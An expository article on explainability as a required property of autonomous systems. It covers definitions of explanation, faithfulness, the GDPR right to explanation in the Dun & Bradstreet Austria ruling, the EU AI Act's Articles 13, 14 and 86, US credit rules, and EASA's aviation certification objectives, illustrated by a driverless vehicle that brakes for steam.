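# Explainability as a required property of autonomous systems

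## Autonomous systems, explanations and system properties

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, warehouse robots and software agents that place orders or write code. Explainability is the ability of such a system to supply explanations, which are information that helps a particular person understand why or how the system behaved as it did. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on explanation since the 1970s. Laws, regulators' guidance and engineering standards now call for explainability, much as they call for safety or reliability. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much requiring it can achieve.

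### A vehicle that brakes at an empty junction

Suppose a driverless delivery vehicle brakes hard as it approaches an empty junction on a clear morning. The driver of the car behind cannot stop in time, runs into it and hurts her neck. Nobody is in the delivery vehicle, but a remote supervisor who monitors several such vehicles from an office sees an alert on his screen.

Everyone involved asks why the vehicle braked, but they want different answers. A plain sentence is enough for the customer waiting for the parcel, as it would be for a passenger. The supervisor has seconds to decide whether the vehicle should move off again, so he needs to know what the software has detected and whether it still detects it. An engineer wants enough detail to reproduce the fault, including the sensor reading and the software version. The certifier, who decides whether vehicles of this type may use the road,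 cares more about how often such stops will recur than about this one. An investigator has to reconstruct the sequence of events from evidence that nobody could have altered afterwards. The injured driver wants a reason that she can dispute, because it affects who pays. Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, similarly contrasts a software engineer debugging a system with a lawyer preparing a civil liability case over its malfunction.

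The case is invented, but it closely resembles real events. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into sudden braking by vehicles of Zoox, a robotaxi company. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries, and Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to change their software. Zoox said that in one San Francisco crash, a motorcycle approached fast from behind and crossed the lane from left to right, and the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". That explanation would satisfy a newspaper reader, but an engineer would also ask why the software predicted a collision with a motorcycle that was trying to get past.

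The same outward behaviour can have different causes. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes test drivers injured by hard braking. Some of the stops had no clear reason, some happened after the car detected road debris that did not exist, and some happened because an internal problem shut down the autonomous systems completely. A driver behind could not tell a stop for a phantom obstacle from one caused by an internal shutdown. Suppose, in the case of the delivery vehicle, that steam from a manhole drifted across the junction and an image-recognition network labelled it a pedestrian.

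### What makes a system explainable

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, define explanation by its effect on the recipient. A representation E of some information is an explanation of an aspect X for a target group G if and only if any representative member of G comes to understand X by processing E. A system is explainable by some means M, with respect to X and G, if M can produce such an E. The definition is relational, so a claim that a system is explainable must specify which aspect of the system is explainable and to whom.

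Their example is a car navigation system that directs the driver off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity because a traffic message service has reported an accident on the skipped stretch. An engineer can read this reason in the message log, but the average driver cannot. For the driver, a symbol on the map at the place of the accident is enough. The log and the symbol contain the same relevant information, but each explains the detour to a different group. The symbol still counts as an explanation for drivers even if one of them has never learned to read maps, because the definition applies only to representative members of the group.

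The explanation can also come from outside the system. A manual that engineers wrote in advance and an expert hired by the injured driver's lawyer both count as means of explanation. Bohlender and Köhl reserve the term "self-explainable" for a system that produces its own explanations. They also allow that some aspects of a system may be impossible to explain, because there may be no means of producing a suitable explanation.

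They left one element, the context, to later work. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) added it in *Exploring Explainability*, after reviewing 229 papers and holding a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. In their definition, a system is explainable with respect to an aspect, relative to an addressee and in a context, which depends on such things as time pressure and the stakes. For example, the remote supervisor is the same addressee asking about the same stop during the alert and at the debriefing next morning, but an account that suits the debriefing is useless to him during the alert.

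Bohlender and Köhl concede that this definition moves the difficulty from the word "explanation" to the word "understanding", but reply that understanding is more tangible, since psychologists already study it. The reply is fair, but the harder task remains of establishing whether someone has understood. They insist that thinking one understands is not enough, and suggest looking at effects, such as whether an engineer can find and fix the bug after reading the explanation. They note that even this can mislead, because an engineer who is simply given the fix can apply it without understanding anything. Chazette and colleagues are more optimistic and count measurability as an advantage of the definition, because questionnaires and usability tests can probe what a person has understood. How well a questionnaire does this depends on its questions. Asking the supervisor whether he found the message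 clear records his impression of having understood, whereas asking him to predict what the vehicle will do at the next cloud of steam comes closer to measuring his understanding.

### Transparency, interpretability and faithfulness

Explainability, transparency and interpretability do not yet have universally accepted definitions, as Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop on building and verifying such systems. The terms do mark real differences, however, so it is useful to distinguish them.

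Transparency is the availability of information, whether or not it helps anyone to understand. If the delivery company publishes every sensor log from the junction, it has been transparent, even if the injured driver still does not understand what happened. Farrell and colleagues therefore treat transparency as a quality that makes the capability of explanation possible. The company could also explain without being transparent, by telling the driver in one clear sentence that the software mistook steam for a person but releasing no data. She would then have no way to check the explanation.

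An interpretable model is one simple enough that a person can follow its calculation directly. An example is a short list of rules, such as one that tells the vehicle to brake whenever an object labelled "pedestrian" is within its stopping distance. A deep neural network is not interpretable in this sense because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them why it labelled steam as a pedestrian. Engineers use post hoc explanations for such models, usually produced by a separate method after the output. For an image network, the explanation is often a heat map that highlights the parts of the picture with the most influence on the label. *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* (2021) makes the corresponding distinction between ante hoc systems, which are designed to allow human insight from the start, and post hoc systems, which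 need additional methods to explain their decisions. Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off in which symbolic approaches, which reason with explicit rules or goals, are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned approaches typically scale better.

A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. It is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually caused the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces the reader. An explanation can easily have one quality without the other. If a vehicle brakes for steam, the explanation that it braked for a pedestrian who then stepped back is false but more convincing than the true one. Bohlender and Köhl allow for this difference by separating information, which on their account cannot be false, from its representation, which can misrepresent. A made-up explanation may look just like a faithful one, but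 it lacks the information about the system that understanding requires.

Schwammberger (2024) draws a related distinction between an explanation's correctness and its goodness, meaning how well it fits the audience and context. She assigns correctness to systems engineering, which should derive explanations from the system's specifications, and goodness to the social sciences. Goodness is a worthwhile aim, since a correct explanation is of little use if nobody can follow it, whereas an explanation that is plausible but not faithful is only a hazard.

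### Properties, requirements and tests

Engineers use "system property" to mean something true of a system that they can state and check, such as its top speed or stopping distance. Many properties belong to the system as a whole rather than to any single part. Stopping distance depends on the tyres, the load, the brakes and the software's reaction time, so nobody can determine it by inspecting the brakes alone.

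A requirement states a property that the system must have. Functional requirements specify what a system must do, for example that a vehicle must stop for a pedestrian in its path. Non-functional requirements specify how well or in what manner it must do so, such as how reliable, secure and easy to use it must be. Chazette and colleagues use a common definition of non-functional requirements as attributes of a system or constraints on it. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010:2023 divides software quality into nine characteristics, including reliability, security, maintainability and safety. Explainability is not one of the nine, but Farrell and colleagues include it among the capabilities an autonomous system should have.

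Researchers disagree about whether explainability is a functional or a non-functional requirement. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) classify it as non-functional in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, and most later work has followed them. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) argue the opposite in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*. Writing out specific requirements resolves part of the disagreement. A delivery vehicle, for example, might reasonably need both "After an emergency stop, the vehicle shall name the object that triggered it", which describes a function, and "A trained supervisor shall understand the message within five seconds", which describes how well that function serves its user.

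Engineers distinguish verification from validation when they check a requirement. Verification shows by proof, analysis or test that a system meets a stated specification. Validation shows that the specification and the system meet the real need. Farrell and colleagues point out that nearly all verification needs a specification, and that many specifications pair assumptions with guarantees, so that if certain properties hold beforehand, the system ensures others afterwards. The delivery vehicle's specification might guarantee that the vehicle will stop before it reaches any pedestrian, assuming the perception software labels pedestrians correctly.

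The software did not violate that specification at the junction, because the assumption failed and, in any case, the vehicle hit no pedestrian. The specification did not cover needless stops or cars following close behind, and a verifier could have proved the software correct the day before the crash. Validation is needed to find such gaps, and it has to consider the whole operational design domain, the range of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work. Explanations also need both verification and validation. A test can verify that the supervisor's message appears in time and identifies the same object as the log. Validation has to establish whether he then makes a better decision, which cannot be determined by inspecting the software.

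### Why explaining one component does not explain the system

Research on explainable AI has mostly concerned single models, such as why a network rejected a loan application. Winikoff argues that such work is necessary but not sufficient, because a realistic autonomous system has several components that work on different principles. He imagines a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. When an investigator asks why it did not stop, the system answers that a car was close behind and that no alternative manoeuvre was available. The investigator asks further about the lack of alternatives and eventually learns that the image-processing module had failed to classify the pedestrian as human, because the packages he was carrying hid him.

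The car in this scenario could have three components. One handles sensing and continuous control, another applies rules to common situations, and a planner handles unusual situations by giving priority to avoiding harm to pedestrians, then damage to occupied vehicles, then damage to property. All three may contribute to a single failure to stop. For example, the sensing component detects an obstacle but rules out braking because of the car behind, the rules component finds no safe lane change, and the planner then chooses to slow down and hit the obstacle as the least bad option. A complete explanation of any one component would cover only part of this decision, and quite possibly not the part the investigator needs.

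Winikoff therefore proposes a separate explainer for each component, which draws on that component's own "black box" (a recorder of its execution, not an opaque model). Users ask questions through a single interface that hides this division. Answers refer from one component to another, so a question about a lane change can lead back to the camera data behind it. Winikoff presents a design and a list of open problems but reports no implementation. One problem is what to do when no single component was responsible. Questions of the form "why did you not do Y?" are also difficult, because the recorders may hold no trace of an option that the software never considered.

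The argument is persuasive for the delivery vehicle. In the usual chain that BGR describes, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the surroundings, software combines their signals and estimates the risk of collision, and a braking system converts the software's command into force on the wheels. A heat map over the camera image may explain why the network classified steam as a pedestrian, but not why the planner selected full braking over a gentler stop, why it gave so little weight to the car behind, or why the other sensors' data did not override the camera's.

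The system can also include people. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, concerns an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026 it stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The vehicle sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. No crash followed, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause. An explanation of the software alone would correctly show that the vehicle moved off after a human said the signals were inactive. It would leave out what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, and why the design let a single mistaken answer decide what the vehicle did.

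### From expert systems to requirements

Some AI systems could explain their conclusions before neural networks made this difficult. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could show which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis, and other expert systems of the period had similar features. Neural networks contain no such rules, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract some from trained networks. In the late 2010s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a programme on explainable AI to develop models that users could understand without losing much performance. Explainability became a topic in requirements engineering in 2019, when Köhl and colleagues asked how to elicit, specify and verify it as engineers do other requirements. Standards and laws followed, including IEEE 7001, a standard on the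 transparency of autonomous systems, and the EU AI Act.

People demand different things of autonomous systems. Some hold that the operator owes reasons to the injured driver and anyone else harmed by an automated decision. Others want explanations for supervision, because a person needs to know why the vehicle stopped to judge when to overrule it. Accident investigators mainly need records made at the time and protected from later alteration. Opponents of all these demands argue that certifiers should require verified behaviour instead of explanations, in this case evidence that the vehicle does not brake for steam. The engineering claim is that engineers can specify and test explainability once somebody has fixed the aspect, the audience and the context. Köhl and colleagues hope eventually to see a standard process for certifying it.

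## Reasons owed to the people a decision affects

Many lawyers and philosophers hold that an organisation which lets a machine decide about people owes those people reasons, because they need reasons to object effectively. Suppose a lender's program refuses an applicant, and she suspects that it counted somebody else's debts as hers or marked her down for her postcode. Either would be a good ground for complaint, but she cannot raise it until she knows what information the program used. Without reasons she can only repeat that she disagrees, and whoever hears the complaint has little to examine. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), reasoning that a right to contest an automated decision does not fully protect people who cannot understand why it went against them.

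People can, to some extent, contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it if a human makes the decision again. A bank employee who reassesses an application from the original documents does not need to know why the program refused it. But the applicant still does not know which documents to send or which entry to correct. If people are owed reasons so that they can contest decisions, an explanation should be judged by whether they can use it to object.

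### What the GDPR grants

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains three relevant passages. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

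Article 15(1)(h), part of the right of access to one's own data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and envisaged consequences. Neither article contains the word "explanation", but Recital 71 lists a right to an explanation of the decision reached among the safeguards. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, guide its interpretation but create no rights by themselves.

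*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes an explanation of how a system works in general, such as the criteria it applies, from an explanation of one decision, such as the weight each factor had in one person's case. It concludes that the GDPR requires only the general explanation. Legislators had considered putting an explanation of the decision among the binding safeguards but left it in the recital. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, which cover what organisations must disclose when they obtain someone's data, and at that stage there is usually no decision to explain. The phrase "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi did not welcome this result, and they recommended that legislators add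 the right.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. They argued that it must be enough for her to contest the decision, since the GDPR gives her a right to do so. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated so neatly from explaining the decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so someone who understood how it worked and had her own data could work out why it had refused her.

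The two sides disagreed mostly about method, with one giving more weight to the regulation's wording and drafting history and the other to its purpose. Wachter and colleagues correctly argued that a recital cannot create a right. Their comparison with Articles 13 and 14 was weaker, because a person can also use the right of access after a decision, when there is something specific to explain.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

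The question reached the Court of Justice through an Austrian case about a customer identified as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had explained her score by saying that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to do so, saying the company had already told her enough, and CK challenged that refusal in court.

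Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert listed the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, the intervals within which different data received the same value, and the personal data behind the score, such as date of birth, address and sex. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the profiling actually used had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

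The rating company, and not only the phone operator, could count as having taken a decision. The Court of Justice had dealt with that point in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make or end a contract.

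The Court of Justice compared the language versions of the GDPR to establish what "meaningful" requires. The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest useful information, the Romanian word relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish words important information. The English and German words can refer to both intelligibility and value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. To interpret "the logic involved", they drew on the Czech and Polish versions, whose terms translate as "procedure" and "principles". CK was therefore entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the specific result.

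The judges followed Advocate General Richard de la Tour's 2024 opinion in calling this a "genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and its result. This goes beyond the right to general information that Wachter and colleagues had found in the text, and the judges reasoned from purpose much as Selbst and Powles had. They based the right on Article 15(1)(h) and used Recital 71 only to interpret that article, so the right can no longer be rejected on the ground that recitals are not binding.

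### Formulas, counterfactuals and secrets

Under the ruling, the company has to find a simple way of describing the rationale or the criteria, and CK must be able to understand which of her personal data it used. Sending only a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step of the processing, does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Either would disclose more without helping CK understand. The company also cannot refuse on the grounds that its processing is too complicated to explain.

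The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Philosophers call such statements counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) had recommended them, partly because a company can give them without disclosing how its model works.

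Counterfactuals are easy to understand, but they can be selective. Suppose a company scores customers with up to 50 points for age and up to 50 for address, and accepts anyone with 60. A customer with 30 points for age and 25 for address falls five points short. She would have passed with an address worth 30 points or in an older age band worth 35. A company that preferred not to discuss its use of addresses could truthfully tell her only about age. The judgment limits this tactic by requiring that she can tell which of her data the company used. It does not require the company to show that counting address is sensible, although she can raise the question once she knows.

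The judges gave CK less help with checking whether an explanation is true. She can verify her own personal data under the general right of access, and the company must explain any difference between the result it reported to her and the one it used. But the judges did not grant her the expert's list of other people's scores. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR therefore did not permit an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

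A company can thus no longer end the matter by declaring its method secret. But CK may have to rely on an official to check whether the company told her the truth, and she had already received one account that seemed to contradict the facts. The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement, which is hard to meet for companies that explain opaque models with post hoc methods of uncertain reliability. The procedure was also slow, since the judgment came more than five years after the company had lost in the Austrian court and sent the case back to Vienna for a decision.

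### Article 86 of the AI Act

The judgment concerns solely automated decisions. It would probably not have helped CK if an employee of the operator had seriously weighed her score against other evidence before refusing her. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a right that covers such cases. The European Commission's *Article 86*, as consolidated in July 2026, gives a right to an explanation to any person affected by a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the decision. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer. The provider, the company that developed the system, owes an explanation only if it is also the deployer.

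The right covers only systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. These uses include recruitment and the management of workers, credit scoring, public benefits, education, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The right excludes point 2 of the annex, critical infrastructure, which covers safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Article 86 gives no reason for the exclusion, but one may be that such systems are seldom used to make decisions about named people.

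The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and she must believe that it adversely affects her health, safety or fundamental rights. If these conditions hold, the deployer owes her a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can restrict this right for particular systems.

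Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, takes this to include the GDPR, so Article 86 would matter only when the GDPR gives a person no right to an explanation.

The person may receive less than CK was promised. A rejected job applicant might learn that a program ranked her fortieth of sixty candidates and that the manager interviewed the first ten. This describes the system's role and perhaps the main element of the decision, but it does not explain why she came fortieth. A court could hold that the "main elements" include the reasons for a decisive ranking, but this is not clear from the article.

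### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

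Article 86 was not postponed with them, because the Omnibus left its chapter, Chapter IX, on the general timetable. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, an online edition of the amended text, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general date, so the right has formally applied since then. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies not to assume that every deadline was extended and advises them to check the date of each obligation separately.

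The right probably has little practical effect before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the legislators postponed Article 6, the rule for classifying them. Being on the existing list in Annex III is not quite enough to make a system high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. This is an inference from the text, and a court could disagree.

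Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before Chapter III takes effect only if the design later changes significantly. If one unit of a model meets that deadline, later units of the same model are also covered by the exception. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged scoring system after December 2027 without owing explanations under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The GDPR may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU institutions were still negotiating proposed amendments to it when the Omnibus became law.

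### The United States

The United States has no general right of this kind, but since the 1970s the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have entitled people refused credit to the specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a circular on how this duty applies to lenders that use complex algorithms, but it withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal removed an official interpretation but did not change the statute, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Colorado went further in 2024 with a broad AI Act, but it will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, which will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's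 company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, for instance in employment or education. After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language, and the consumer can have wrong data corrected and ask for human review (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). This description could be much less detailed than the specific reasons a refused borrower receives, and a good deal depends on the rules that the state's attorney general must issue by 1 January 2027.

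### What the driver behind the braking vehicle could ask for

These rights suit credit, jobs and benefits because in each case an organisation uses data about a known person to reach a result about her. The delivery vehicle braked for steam, and nothing about the injured driver as an individual led it to brake, even if its rear camera recorded her number plate. If the junction is in the EU, she has an argument under the GDPR, since the software acted alone and a neck injury is surely a significant effect. But Recital 71 describes decisions that evaluate personal aspects of someone, and the right in CK's case concerns the use of a person's own data to reach a result.

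The wider reading would also have strange consequences. Article 22 allows the decisions it covers only under a contract, a law with safeguards or explicit consent. If it covered emergency braking, the company would need special legislation or the consent of every nearby driver before its vehicles could stop. The article's remedies would not fit either, because a human reviewer can reverse a refusal of credit but cannot undo a collision.

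The AI Act does not help her. Road vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, which lists products that have their own safety legislation. Under the European Union's amending regulation, only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in these products, and Article 86 is not one of them. Section B also covers civil aviation, and the Omnibus added machinery, so Article 86 generally does not cover inspection drones or warehouse robots either. The European Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028, but it does not have to include Article 86. The result would probably be the same in Colorado, because the definition in Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* covers technology that processes personal data, and a hard stop is unlikely to count as a consequential decision about a consumer.

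The driver could still use the ordinary right of access to request footage in which she is identifiable, subject to the rights of other people who appear in it. She would then have data but no explanation of the stop.

Other decisions connected with the same vehicle could fall within these rights. If the delivery company's software rated the remote supervisor's reaction times and his manager cut his shifts as a result, Article 86 could apply once the high-risk rules take effect, because Annex III includes the management of workers. If the driver's insurer used a program that automatically found her at fault for the crash and refused her claim, she could ask under the GDPR how it reached that result. She might learn that the program assigns fault to whoever hits the vehicle in front, regardless of why that vehicle stopped. That would show her what to contest, but to succeed she would need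 to show that the stop was needless, and the evidence for that is in the delivery company's records.

### A duty on organisations that depends on design

All these duties fall on organisations. CK's claim was against a company, and Article 86 binds the deployer. Neither provision requires the scoring program itself to be explainable, and a company could in principle comply by having an employee write a good letter. But the employee can report only what the system makes available. To tell CK which data led to her score, the company must have kept those data as they were when it calculated the score. To explain why the reported result differed from the one it used, it must know which version of the scoring rule produced each. To say what would have changed the outcome, it must be able to rerun the same version with one value altered. Engineers have to build in these capabilities before the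 first customer complains, because nobody can reliably reconstruct an overwritten record or a discarded model.

The problem is harder when one company builds the system and another owes the explanation. A bank that buys a scoring system can explain its own procedure, but it depends on the provider for the reasons behind a score. Article 13 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, but it is in the postponed part of the Act. On a literal reading, deployers have owed explanations since August 2026, sixteen months before providers have to build systems that make those explanations possible. This is a further reason to doubt that Article 86 can have much effect before December 2027.

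In the insurance dispute, whether the driver can get an explanation also depends on the vehicle's design. Suppose the insurer agrees to reconsider and asks the delivery company why its vehicle stopped. If the vehicle stored the camera image, the label "pedestrian" and the software version, an engineer can establish that it mistook steam for a pedestrian and braked. If it stored only the words "emergency stop", the company can't explain the stop to the driver even if it is willing to.

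## Explanations for the people who supervise the system

A supervisor uses an explanation to decide what should happen next, whereas a borrower uses one to challenge a refusal that has already been made. The argument is that anyone who may have to overrule an autonomous system needs to know what it is doing, why, and when not to rely on it. The remote supervisor of the delivery vehicle, for example, has to choose between leaving it at the junction and ordering it to move off. If his screen shows only "emergency stop", he has to guess. If it shows that the camera software reports a pedestrian but the radar and lidar report nothing in the same place, he has reason to suspect a mistake.

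A supervisor who can overrule a vehicle's decision to stop makes it safer only if he does so more often when the vehicle is wrong than when it is right. Approving every stop adds nothing to safety, and overruling stops at random makes the vehicle more dangerous. An explanation can help him tell right decisions from wrong ones, but so can other information. At a junction the live camera picture is probably better, because he can see for himself whether the road is empty. Explanations are more useful when a person cannot check the output directly, as when a program advises a pilot to avoid weather that is still an hour away. Whether explanations help people catch more errors has to be tested by experiment, but lawmakers have largely assumed that they do.

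### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks and, where applicable, what the system can do to explain its output. For example, if a recruitment program gives a candidate a score of 62, an employer needs to know whether that number is a probability, a percentile or a sum of points, and whether the program is less accurate for people with foreign diplomas, to use the score appropriately.

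Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The provider may build the necessary measures into the system or identify them for the deployer to put in place.

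Much of this describes a person's state of mind, but an engineer can derive features from it. A recruiter can't notice an anomaly unless the program gives her some idea of what is usual, perhaps by flagging an application in a format it has rarely processed. To interpret a low score correctly, she needs to be able to find out that a two-year gap in employment caused it. Disregarding the score does little good if the program has already emailed the rejection, so the program has to hold the decision until she acts. To stop safely, a system needs a safe state to stop in, which is easy to arrange for a recruitment program and hard for a vehicle on a motorway.

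The Act does not require a reason for every output. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary on the Polish legal portal In Principle, points out that mechanisms to help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene are required only "where appropriate", and infers that the legislators did not mean to force every provider to build them. A provider could therefore argue that a well-documented score, read alongside the application, already allows effective oversight. That argument is good when the recruiter can check the program's results in a minute, but poor when she cannot check them at all. Neither article will apply to uses such as recruitment before December 2027.

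### The route through sector rules

Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to the delivery vehicle or to an airliner, because Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in the products listed in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act. Instead, the Act amends the laws that govern those products. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's framework law on aviation safety. The European Commission must now take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which include Articles 13 and 14, when it adopts certain detailed rules about AI systems that serve as safety components. Articles 107 and 109 make similar amendments to the laws on the approval and general safety of motor vehicles.

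The duty therefore falls on the rule-makers. The manufacturer of an autopilot will have to meet whatever requirements the aviation rules eventually contain, and the drafters of those rules have more freedom because they must "take into account" Article 14 rather than "apply" it. This indirect approach is sensible because cockpits already have requirements on alarms, displays and crew workload, and rules written with credit scoring in mind could conflict with them. But it is slow, and until the sector rules incorporate Article 14, the article does not determine what the supervisor of a driverless vehicle sees on screen. Aviation provides the most detailed indication of what such rules might look like.

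### Explainability in aviation certification

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's technical rules for flying. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out the objectives the agency expects to apply when companies seek approval for machine-learning systems.

In conventional certification, engineers write requirements, derive a design from them, write code to that design and trace the code back to the requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why neural networks do not fit DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. A network's behaviour comes from its training, and the requirements specify neither the training process nor the resulting weights. The agency's answer is learning assurance, supplemented by explainability. Learning assurance is evidence that the developers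 have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component performs as required, including on data it was not trained on.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. This definition depends on audience and context, much like the one Chazette and colleagues proposed, and explicitly requires the information to be reliable.

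The concept paper then divides explainability by audience. "Development and post-ops" explainability serves engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators, who want to know in detail how the model works internally and usually have time to study it. "Operational" explainability serves pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who need explanations suited to their immediate task. The agency's first roadmap had treated explainability as a single building block of trustworthy AI. Issue 02 moved the development part next to learning assurance and the operational part into human factors, beside interface design and teamwork. The move is reasonable because the two parts require different evidence. An engineer can check at a desk whether a heat map reveals a flaw in a network, but establishing whether pilots absorb a message in ten seconds requires a trial with them.

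One of EASA's examples is an assistant that proposes where an aircraft should divert. Suppose a passenger has a suspected heart attack, and the assistant recommends airport B although airport A is nearer.

### What engineers and investigators need

The first of the paper's explainability objectives, which run from EXP-01 to EXP-19, concern people other than end users. EXP-01 requires the applicant to list those who need explanations, along with their roles and expected expertise, and EXP-02 requires it to identify what each of them needs. At a minimum, explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias and help to show that the model has no unintended behaviours. For example, a developer of the diversion program might discover that it favours airports to which crews often diverted in the past, regardless of the airports' current condition.

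EXP-03 requires the applicant to document the methods that will meet these needs. Some methods describe the model as a whole, for instance by finding the images that most strongly activate part of an image network. Others, such as heat maps, describe a single output. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative because most of them suit only image networks, and it expects research to produce better ones.

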